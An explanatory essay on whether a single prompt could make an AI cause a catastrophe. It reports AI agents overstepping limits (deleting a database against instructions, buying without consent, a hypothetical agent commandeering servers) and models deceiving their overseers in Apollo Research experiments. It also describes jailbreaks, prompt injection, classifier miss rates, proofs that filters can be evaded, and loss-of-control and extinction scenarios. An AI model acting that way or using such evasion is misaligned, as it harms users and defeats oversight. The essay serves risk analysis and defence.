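# Could a single prompt to a capable AI model cause a catastrophe?

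## What does it mean to say that one prompt could cause a catastrophe?

A prompt is the text or other input that someone gives an artificial intelligence (AI) model to get an answer or an action. Most prompts ask for something ordinary, such as a draft email or computer code. Some researchers fear that the wrong prompt, given to a capable enough model, could lead to a very large number of deaths. The journalist Stephen Witt described that fear in "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", a New York Times essay published on 10 October 2025. He imagines someone telling an AI, in a short prompt, that its only goal is to avoid being turned off.

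Witt talked to people who break through the safeguards of AI models for a living, and concluded that a determined user can usually find a way past them. He drew on experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which models misled the people they were working for when the models' goals conflicted with their instructions. He also used data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task an AI can finish on its own, which showed that this length was growing exponentially. He infers, roughly, that if systems keep growing more skilled, sometimes deceive and never have perfect safeguards, then one day a bad instruction may be enough to cause a disaster. That inference could be wrong even if everything he reported is accurate.

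His sources disagreed about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of the field, told him that he had trouble sleeping. According to the passage reprinted in Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, Bengio feared that an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen and use it to eliminate humanity. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, expected an era of prosperity. The Fox columnist expected readers to remember the man who can't sleep, and he was probably right, but the vividness of a fear doesn't show how likely the feared event is. Evidence can support or undermine the title's claim only if we know what its words refer to.

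### Models, agents and safeguards

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts and chaired by Bengio, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Most current models learn from data rather than follow rules written by hand. A system is one or more models plus the other parts that make them usable, such as a chat window. A company can put the same model into many systems, and a prompt that is harmless in one system may do damage in another.

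A prompt can include more than what a user types. The developer of a chatbot usually gives the model standing instructions before the user writes anything, and another program can send it a prompt with no person involved. Any web page or email the model reads during a task is also input, so a stranger can put instructions there for a model that is working for someone else. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

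An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, in pursuit of a goal, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits. In 2026, a contributor to the London Review of Books wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "doesn't just generate replies but actually does things". It downloads files, runs programs, and tests and repairs the code it has written. He asked it to find a version of an old Star Trek computer game. A single request like this can lead to many searches, downloads and corrections that the user didn't individually request. How much these actions can change in the world depends on the agent's access, meaning its tools, accounts, networks and permissions.

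Deployment means putting a model to use with particular users, particular access and a particular degree of oversight. Here the term covers the developer's internal use and tests in which a model has live tools, as well as release to customers, which is often all it refers to. Such tests are included because a model under test can affect a real network if somebody has connected it to one. Bengio and colleagues observe that the social impact of a given level of capability depends partly on how and where people deploy the system and on how others respond.

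Safeguards stand between a prompt and any harm, and Witt's essay conflates two of them, trained refusal and classifiers. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it to decline certain requests, often by having people rate its answers and using the ratings as a reward signal. The tendency to decline is stored in the same numerical parameters as everything else the model has learned. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads the request, the answer, or both, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. It doesn't change the model, so it can still block an answer after a user has talked the model out of refusing, and the trained refusal remains if the developer switches the classifier off.

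Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, gets the trained refusal but doesn't have to run a classifier, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. If a model stays on a company's servers, the company can add or tighten a classifier overnight without retraining the model.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a whole class of harmful requests. To judge a headline that somebody has "jailbroken" a model, a reader would also need to know which safeguard failed, for which requests, and whether the model's answer was any good.

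### Where catastrophe begins

Witt's title concerns the end of the world, but most public discussion and nearly all regulation use a much lower bar for catastrophe. The most convenient public definition is in California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety and a milder successor to a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

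The text, which a public archive of AI legislation reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes: the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

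- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Catastrophe here means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds the law uses. This definition leaves out the law's other limits. For example, the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but a smaller model could in principle do just as much harm.

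The 50-person threshold is arbitrary. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the number as 100, alongside the same $1 billion in damage, and legislators later cut it to 50. The threshold is also far below the scale implied by Witt's title. The world's population is roughly 160 million times larger than 50, so evidence that a prompt could cause a catastrophe in California's sense would be only weak evidence that one could cause human extinction. Equally, finding extinction far-fetched is not a reason to dismiss the possibility of an event that kills 60 people.

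The statute's phrase "materially contribute" sets a weaker requirement than "cause". A prompt is never the only cause of a harm, since people also built the model, connected it to other systems and may have failed to monitor it. The sensible question is whether the harm would have happened without the prompt and the model's response to it. The legislators also excluded information from a model if the public can get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A later California State Assembly analysis lists that exemption among the amendments to the bill. The exemption seems right because a model that repeats the contents of a library book adds little to the danger the library already posed.

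"One prompt" also needs a definition. An instruction that sends an agent through a thousand steps counts as one prompt, because nobody had to add anything after the first message. A weapons project in which a person consults a chatbot every day for a year does not count. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because a single message that works may have taken its author months of failed attempts to find.

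### Four readings of the claim

The claim that one prompt could cause a catastrophe can mean four different things. Witt's evidence is spread across them, and evidence for one can't replace evidence for another. A broken safeguard is mainly evidence about what a chatbot might tell a malicious person. METR's curve is evidence about what an agent can do unaided, and Apollo's experiments are evidence about whether a system would work against the people in charge of it.

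**One answer helps a person carry out an attack.** Somebody who wants to kill many people asks a model for help, gets past the safeguards and receives an answer that makes the attack possible. The person still has to obtain the materials, do the work and release the result. The model's contribution is called uplift, the difference between what the person can do with the model and what they could do with other available means. Researchers measure uplift by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and one with, say, only the internet, and comparing how they do. A successful jailbreak cannot replace such a study, because it doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer. A developer's caution cannot replace one either. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests *could not rule out* meaningful help to novices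 in developing biological weapons. That is a good reason for safeguards, but it does not show that the models would give such help.

**One instruction goes to an agent with access.** The system does the damage itself, through accounts and networks that somebody has given it. The instruction may or may not be malicious. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to buy a ticket for a popular concert. The agent starts cloud servers that pose as millions of buyers, which improves the user's odds but crowds out everyone else. The agent was trying to do what the user asked, but it chose a harmful way to do it. The harm here falls far short of 50 casualties, but an agent that behaved the same way with access to a hospital network or a payment system could do much more damage.

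The evidence for this reading has to come from agents at work, with a record of what access they had, what they did with it and who could have stopped them. A low rate of harmful answers in chatbot tests is only limited evidence that the same model will be safe when it is given passwords. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models running as chatbots. It concludes that a safe model is not enough, and that developers also have to design the agent's prompts, tools and environment with safety in mind.

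**One text compromises many systems.** An attacker could hide instructions in a web page, document or message that thousands of agents will read while they work for other people. The attacker may not be a user of any of those systems, and the actual users may have asked for something as harmless as a summary. Schneier distinguishes prompt injection from his genies because the attacker is tricking the AI, whereas the genie's owner is working with it. The scale of the harm would come from the number of systems that read the text, so none of them would have to be especially powerful.

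A demonstration against one agent is weak evidence for this claim. The claim also depends on how many systems share the same weakness, how many would read the same text, what access they have, whether a hijacked agent can pass the text on, and how quickly defenders would notice. The California statute has no separate category for such an event, but its clause on unsupervised crimes would probably cover many hijacked agents stealing money without supervision.

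**Someone gives one goal to a system far more capable than today's.** This reading is the closest to Witt's title, and it covers his imagined prompt. An order to avoid shutdown is dangerous only if the system can outmanoeuvre the people trying to shut it down. The result would be what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the most extreme version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As The Spectator recounts it, they imagine a computer called Sable, with 200,000 chips running in parallel, and hold that humanity "does not stand a chance" once some AIs reach superintelligence. The prompt matters little in their story, because humans would be irrelevant to the system's designs even if nobody typed anything malicious.

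The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes, adding that nobody knows whether they are possible and that scaling up today's language models won't be nearly enough. Since no such system exists, nobody can test the question directly. The available evidence is limited to arguments, forecasts, and tests on present models, and the test results may not carry over to much stronger ones. The forecasts deserve some suspicion. Eric Oliver, a University of Chicago professor quoted in the Fox News column, says industry leaders have put the chance of AI trying to eradicate humanity at 25%, but that the data behind such estimates "remains mysterious".

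The evidence needed to assess Bengio's pathogen scenario depends on which reading is meant. If a person makes the pathogen with a chatbot's help, the relevant evidence is an uplift study with human volunteers. But Bengio told Witt he feared that an AI would itself engineer the pathogen, and a study showing that novices get no useful help from a model would do little to address that fear.

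## What must be in place before a prompt can do great harm?

On all four readings, the text does nothing by itself. A file that holds the most dangerous prompt anyone could write hurts nobody while it sits on a disk. For a prompt to lead to a catastrophe, five things have to happen:

1. The text reaches a model.
2. The safeguards miss it, either because they fail or because the text doesn't look dangerous.
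3. The model is able to do the harmful thing, or to explain it well enough.
4. The model's access lets it do the damage, or the person who reads its answer has the skill, the materials and the will.
5. Nobody stops the harm in time.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the catastrophe can't happen. Witt's essay is mostly about the text of the prompt and the safeguards. One reply to him is that the model's abilities, what it has access to and how it is overseen determine whether a bad prompt causes a nuisance or a disaster.

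Security analysts often divide risk into broader categories. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Under that framework, a weak safeguard, overgenerous access and a slow response would all count as vulnerabilities. Separating them is useful because different people can fix them. The developer trains the model and runs the classifier, the customer decides which passwords an agent gets, and the person who could shut the agent down may work for neither.

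### One instruction in three settings

Take the instruction "free up disk space". Nobody needs to mean any harm by it, and a classifier that blocked it would be useless.

Suppose someone asks a model in a chat window to free up disk space. The model suggests emptying the recycle bin, uninstalling old programs and looking for large files. If the advice is poor, the user may delete her photographs by following it, but she has to do the deleting herself, and the damage is limited to her own computer.

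Now suppose a company connects the same model to a server as an agent that can read files but can't change them. The agent measures the folders and reports that a very large one has not changed in a year. That folder may be an archive the company must keep by law, but the report does little harm if an administrator checks before deleting anything. Read-only access isn't always safe, since an agent that can read passwords and also send messages can leak them, but this instruction gives it no reason to.

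In the last setting, the agent has credentials for production, meaning the live systems that customers depend on, and the company keeps no backup. The agent finds that database files take up the most space on the disk, mistakes them for leftovers, and deletes them, which satisfies the prompt as worded. This requires no attacker, and the model could be weaker than the one in the chat window. The loss depends on the company's business. A garden furniture seller would lose its orders, while a company that settles payments between banks could conceivably lose close to the $1 billion threshold, although the banks' own records would let it reconstruct much of the lost data.

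A nightly backup that the agent has no credentials to access would limit the loss to about a day's data, without any change to the model or the prompt.

Small accidents of this kind have already happened. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which ran the deception experiments Witt drew on, describe two. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. In the other, a user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, but it bought something without asking. OpenAI had trained Operator to seek consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, but the training failed in this case. An agent with no means of payment could not have made the purchase.

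### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. If a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in a million is malicious, it receives ten malicious requests a day. If the safeguards miss 1% of those, one gets through every ten days on average, or about 36 a year.

That sounds alarming for safeguards that work 99% of the time, and the assumed traffic is modest. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them sent one request a week, there would be 100 million requests a day and, under the same assumptions, 365 misses a year.

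A missed request leads to a catastrophe only if several other conditions are met. Suppose the model can give serious help with one in a hundred of the 36.5 requests missed each year, because most malicious requests are for things like scam emails. Suppose also that one in a hundred of the people who get that help can carry out an attack, and that somebody stops half of the attacks. The expected number of catastrophes is then 36.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.0018 a year, which is one in roughly 550 years. If both one-in-a-hundred figures were one in ten, perhaps because the requests now go to agents with wide access, the same number of misses would lead to about one catastrophe every five and a half years.

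These figures are illustrative, not estimates. They show that a miss rate alone is a poor guide to how often disasters will happen. A tenfold improvement at any link has the same effect on the total, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest one, which for the company with no backup is almost certainly adding a backup.

The calculation assumes that each malicious person asks only once, which makes the safeguards look more effective than they would be against repeated attempts. Someone who tries a hundred wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

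### Why the links fail together

The probabilities of the links can be multiplied only if each one is conditional on all the links before it. For instance, the estimate of the user's skill has to describe people who have already got past the safeguards, and their skill may differ a lot from that of users in general. An easy mistake is to estimate each link separately and multiply the results as though the links were independent.

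The same mistake is familiar from the design of safeguards, where engineers use several layers so that one will catch what another misses, an approach they call defence in depth. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if layer *i* misses an attack with probability *mᵢ*, the attack succeeds with probability *m₁* × *m₂* × *m₃* and so on, provided the layers fail independently.

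That condition matters a great deal. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

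Real systems fall somewhere between those extremes, and software engineers have some evidence about where. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models across 224 problems. Combining five implementations by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. That result concerns programming errors, not dangerous requests, but it is a reason to doubt how much protection a company gets from having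 one AI model check a similar model's work.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI against seven ways they might fail, to see whether the techniques share weaknesses. They tentatively conclude that many of the weaknesses are shared, though this varies notably between techniques. Their analysis is theoretical and deliberately leaves out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a badly aligned system, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of barriers, such as a backup on a disconnected disk, which has no obvious reason to fail at the same time as a classifier.

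The links of the chain are also connected because a person with the patience and expertise to get past the safeguards is probably more likely than the average user to have what it takes to use the answer. Suppose that 1% of malicious users can defeat the safeguards and 1% can carry out an attack. If the two abilities are unrelated, one user in 10,000 has both. If half of those who defeat the safeguards can also carry out the attack, one in 200 has both, which is fifty times as many.

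These conditions can also occur together because of how an organisation is run. A company that gives an agent more access than it needs isn't paying close attention to such things, and may well have neglected its backups and alarms too. More capable models also tend to get more access, because there is more to gain from letting them act. Agents work quickly, which leaves people less time to stop a failure, and Bengio and colleagues observe that agents' autonomy also makes it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm.

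Some of the connections work in the other direction. A developer that believes a model is dangerous may put stricter safeguards on it and watch its users more closely, so that the strongest models are also the best guarded. Which effect is larger depends on how particular companies behave, and that can change when a competitor releases something new.

### What a safeguard cannot see

Even a safeguard that never malfunctioned would miss some harmful requests, because their text often doesn't reveal the harm. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They say that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe is meaningful only if you specify where and how people will use it.

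Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

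They apply the same reasoning to pathogens. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped one. In 2024 they also held that the information was readily available on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues were less sure, writing that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back.

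Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Reviewing an account's history is also easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst may have hundreds of queries to examine.

They still see some use in training models to refuse, and want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. They focus mainly on misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues against ruling out defences in either the model or the system around it, because each sometimes makes sense.

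The reply seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of it in their own list of exceptions. More importantly, their argument isn't reassuring about catastrophe. If a model can't recognise a harmful project from its innocent-looking parts, more harmful requests will get past the safeguards. Preventing harm will then depend more on access limits and oversight, and someone will still have to check that these work.

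That may be difficult when several companies share a system. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe an imaginary support chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. One component fetches his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a passing complaint. Each component responds defensibly to its input. Neumann and Singh note that each organisation typically sees and controls only its own part of the system, so a test of the model alone would miss the problem. They want audits of the combined system to complement tests of models, and their example makes a good case for this, though it is invented and mild.

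### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues, writing about loss of control, give the fullest account of the conditions around a model. They propose that governments and companies focus on three things outside the model, which they call deployment context, affordances and permissions.

Deployment context is the combination of a use and a setting. In their example, transcribing archived documents for an army presents a different risk from helping it choose targets, although both happen in the same institution. They regard a context as high-stakes if a malfunction there would have severe effects and if complexity or lack of time would let one failure set off others. They list critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

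An affordance is a resource or opportunity through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. A system might have access to a social media site, for example, but have permission only to read it, not to post. In the disk-space example, the agent's connection to the database server is an affordance, its right to delete files is a permission, and settling payments is the deployment context. Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, which computer security specialists have long called the principle of least privilege.

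Stix and colleagues focused on external factors because researchers don't understand the internal ones well enough, not because they found that access matters more than ability. Researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities a system would need to escape human control, or at what level those capabilities become dangerous. For instance, they disagree about whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. The same is true of propensities, meaning what a system tends to do in real conditions rather than what it could do at its best. Stix and colleagues say that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal if anyone could build one. Meanwhile, an administrator can limit access, for example by removing a password, without settling these questions.

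They expect the approach to become less effective over time. As systems improve, businesses and governments will have stronger reasons to give them more access, and a sufficiently advanced system might gain access on its own. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control once a catalyst appears.

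The catalyst in Stix and colleagues' account is a malfunction, which they consider necessary for loss of control but insufficient without the state of vulnerability. It may be misalignment, where the system pursues something its developers and users didn't intend, or a "pure malfunction", where it simply goes wrong. They illustrate the latter with an example from older language models. When users asked what a certain strange string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. An innocent prompt had triggered an unknown fault, which did no harm because the model could only answer. They mention misuse and hostile inputs as possible causes of a malfunction but leave the details out of their scope, so the framework covers a malicious prompt only indirectly.

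Stix and colleagues' most pessimistic claim is that, once society is in a state of vulnerability, most paths eventually lead to a loss of control. How urgent that is depends on how long "eventually" means. An event with a 10% chance each year is more likely than not to happen within seven years. At a chance of one in a thousand each year, it takes almost seven centuries to reach the same probability. Both events happen eventually if the odds never change, but only the first is an emergency. Stix and colleagues explicitly decline to estimate likelihoods, which is honest given the evidence, but it means a government can't use their argument to determine which of the two it is facing.

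### The conditions for extinction

More conditions would have to be met for a prompt to cause human extinction. Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a small team that tried to identify these conditions, and he describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change.

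The team judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. It found pathogens more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people alive, more than enough to rebuild the population, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%. To kill everyone, an AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, if an AI could have them manufactured without anyone noticing.

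From these cases the team drew four conditions, all of which an AI would have to meet:

- it has the objective of causing extinction;
- it gains control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- it persuades people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- it can carry on without human support after society begins to collapse.

Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

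A prompt could supply the objective but not the chemical plants. That is a serious problem for the claim in Witt's title. It is hardly a problem for the lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, because the RAND team studied only extinction and set aside anything less, including the collapse of society. An AI system that disabled a hospital network wouldn't need to keep running after its electricity supplier was gone. Of the 12 concrete loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues found in the literature, eight involve great but containable damage. The four RAND conditions can't show that such scenarios are unlikely.

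The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that specialises in such dangers, thinks the conditions are stricter than even extinction requires. It argues that an AI that had taken control from humanity would need no special weapon. It could order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done, and would have billions of years to finish. If that is right, extinction requires only what a permanent loss of human control requires. The argument doesn't make taking control any easier, and a prompt would still need a system capable of doing so.

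### Do most analysts agree?

None of these works includes a poll of analysts on whether catastrophe depends on what a model can do, what it is connected to and who is monitoring it, so they don't justify saying that most analysts think it does. Vermeer mentions surveys in which AI researchers call human extinction a plausible result of AI development, but a researcher could believe that and still think a single prompt makes little difference.

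The assessment by Bengio and colleagues, which has more than 100 contributors, is the best candidate for a collective view. They make no policy recommendations, but they say that layers of safeguards make AI systems more robust. They expect some incidents despite these safeguards, and describe how stronger infrastructure and institutions could help society cope. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. These views fit the chain, but they were not asked about single prompts, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

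The sources also overlap. Charlotte Stix and Sayash Kapoor were both in the writing group for that assessment, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, so it would be a mistake to count the assessment as independent of their own papers.

Several analysts with quite different levels of worry describe the problem in compatible ways. Stix and her colleagues think society is likely to face a loss of control sooner or later, while Narayanan and Kapoor complain about alarm over bioterrorism. Both groups would look beyond the model to find out whether it is dangerous, though they may disagree completely about how likely a disaster is.

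### The match and the gas

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the prompt is the cause. When a man strikes a match in a room full of gas, the explosion also requires the gas and oxygen, but it would be odd to deny that the match caused it. Stix and colleagues use a similar image when they call the catalyst "the spark igniting an otherwise inactive bomb".

The objection is correct as far as it goes. The explosion needed both the match and the gas, so both are causes. A prompt that set off a catastrophe would likewise be one of its causes, and pointing out that other things had to be in place does not by itself refute Witt's title.

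People who ask what caused a gas explosion usually also want to know how to prevent the next one, and in most houses that means dealing with the gas. If the room is full of it, a light switch may ignite it as well as a match, so taking away the match only postpones the explosion. The agent with production credentials and no backup presents the same problem. If it hadn't destroyed the database when told to "free up disk space", it might have done so a week later when told to "tidy up the old files", so a classifier that had somehow learned to block the first instruction might have protected the company for only that week.

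A gasworks has to contain gas, so the sensible rule is to keep matches out, and someone investigating an explosion there should look for what lit the gas. Some AI systems may be similar. An agent that defends a power grid against hackers is useless without deep access to the grid, so its owner might reasonably put most of the effort into controlling who can give it instructions.

The comparison to a match struck in a gas-filled room also understates what a prompt can do. Unlike a match, a prompt can contain a target, a plan or a goal, so it can determine what kind of harm follows as well as when it starts. The gas leak also doesn't excuse someone who strikes the match on purpose, and a court could convict that person while still holding the landlord liable for ignoring the leak.

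## How reliably do safeguards stop dangerous prompts?

When an agent can't work without deep access, as in the power grid example, its owner depends on safeguards to stop dangerous instructions. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 prepared attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, and found none that worked reliably. British government testers had already found reliable attacks in every round of their tests on the same model, often within hours. Both results can be right, because the two groups attacked in different ways and knew different things about the defences.

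### How the layers work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's release, describes several layers of safeguards. The innermost is the model's training to refuse dangerous prompts. While the model writes, activation classifiers monitor its internal calculations for signs that harmful content is coming. If they detect any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

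Two more classifiers check the text of conversations. A fast one checks only whether each conversation is about a sensitive subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. If it is, the text goes to a slower model that OpenAI has trained to apply its rules, which blocks any answer it rates as high-risk.

OpenAI also keeps a safety margin by blocking some requests that are usually innocent. For example, ordinary users can't get help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, although most people who ask are presumably scientists. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, and vetted researchers can apply for access with fewer restrictions.

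Account review is slower. OpenAI's systems look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, and the company may then restrict or ban the account. The review can expose someone who has split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, but it can't take back an answer the person has already read.

OpenAI tolerates that weakness because it doesn't expect one answer to be enough. It assumes that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, and that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If every exchange needed a new jailbreak, even an attacker who had a 90% chance with each one would get through 50 in a row only about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%).

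A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the same method works for each exchange. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that unlock a single task. If one answer can be enough, contrary to OpenAI's assumption, then frequent refusals and later bans protect people much less than the company hopes.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A classifier in effect scores each exchange for danger, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Training a model to refuse involves a similar trade-off, as OpenAI's biology tests of its models without their classifiers show. GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% of the harmless requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 1.1%. But the share of unsafe answers to the most severe requests rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.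 The test questions include attacks by specialist testers, so ordinary users would see different rates.

OpenAI tested its monitoring system on another deliberately hard set of conversations. The system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. It checks both the prompt and the answer. In biology, the prompt check missed 12.3% of cases and the answer check missed 10.3%. If those misses were independent, both checks would miss about 1.3% of cases, but the whole system missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the answer check alone caught 79.8%, so checking the prompt as well added less than one percentage point.

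If all these figures describe the same conversations, the two checks fail largely on the same cases, much as independently written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make their failures less alike, but gives no figure for how well this works.

Even a low false alarm rate can annoy many customers, because harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained its Constitutional Classifiers from a written set of rules about what to allow. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries and increased computing costs by 23.7%. On the invented service with 10 million requests a day, ten of them malicious, a false alarm rate of 0.38% would mean refusing about 38,000 harmless requests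 every day, or 3,800 for each malicious one.

### What Anthropic's classifiers stopped

According to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, Anthropic tried 10,000 synthetic attack prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. A synthetic test is useful for comparing two versions of a defence, but a person trying to break in will look for attacks the test left out.

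Anthropic therefore also asked 183 independent researchers to look for a universal jailbreak in a prototype of the system, and it ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws. Bounty participants found one universal jailbreak, which is a good result for a defence under open attack, though one may be enough for an attacker.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor meant to use less computing power and be harder to break. Its developers first attacked the old system again and identified two classes of attack against it. The new system reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, rather than in isolation as the old one did, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question.

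The new system saves money by screening all traffic with a cheap classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the expensive classifier costs 20 times as much to run and the cheap one forwards 5% of the traffic, the pair costs twice as much as the cheap classifier alone, while using the expensive one for everything would cost 20 times as much. However, an attack the cheap classifier misses never reaches the expensive one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also adds linear probes, very simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations. Anthropic reports in the paper that the new system is more robust and refuses far fewer harmless requests, but that no defence is perfectly robust.

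### Two theoretical limits

Some computer scientists have tried to prove that perfect robustness is impossible. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) analysed a model without any classifier. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, and assume training has given the bad one a very small weight. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the balance between the two, because the model continues like whichever component was more likely to have produced the text so far. If the bad component keeps any weight, and its text is statistically distinguishable from the good component's, some sufficiently long prompt will bring out the bad behaviour.

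Suppose the odds start at one to a million, and each sentence the attacker adds is twice as likely to come from the bad component. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, since 2^20 is roughly a million. In general, the attacker needs about log(1/*α*) / log *r* sentences, where *α* is the starting weight of the bad component and *r* is how many times more likely each sentence is under it. If training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker in this example would need only about ten more sentences.

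The proof doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, and real models may not divide into components as neatly as it assumes. It shows that a prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it with reasonable effort. It also leaves out classifiers, which might detect a long, unusual prompt or block the answer. The proof doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct either, because no prompt can draw out knowledge that a model doesn't have.

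In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can't be protected by any prompt filter that has much less computing power than the model. An attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the model has enough computing power to recover its meaning but the filter doesn't. They also proved a similar result, in certain settings, for filters on the model's answers. This is inconvenient for companies, which want filters that cost much less to run than the models they protect.

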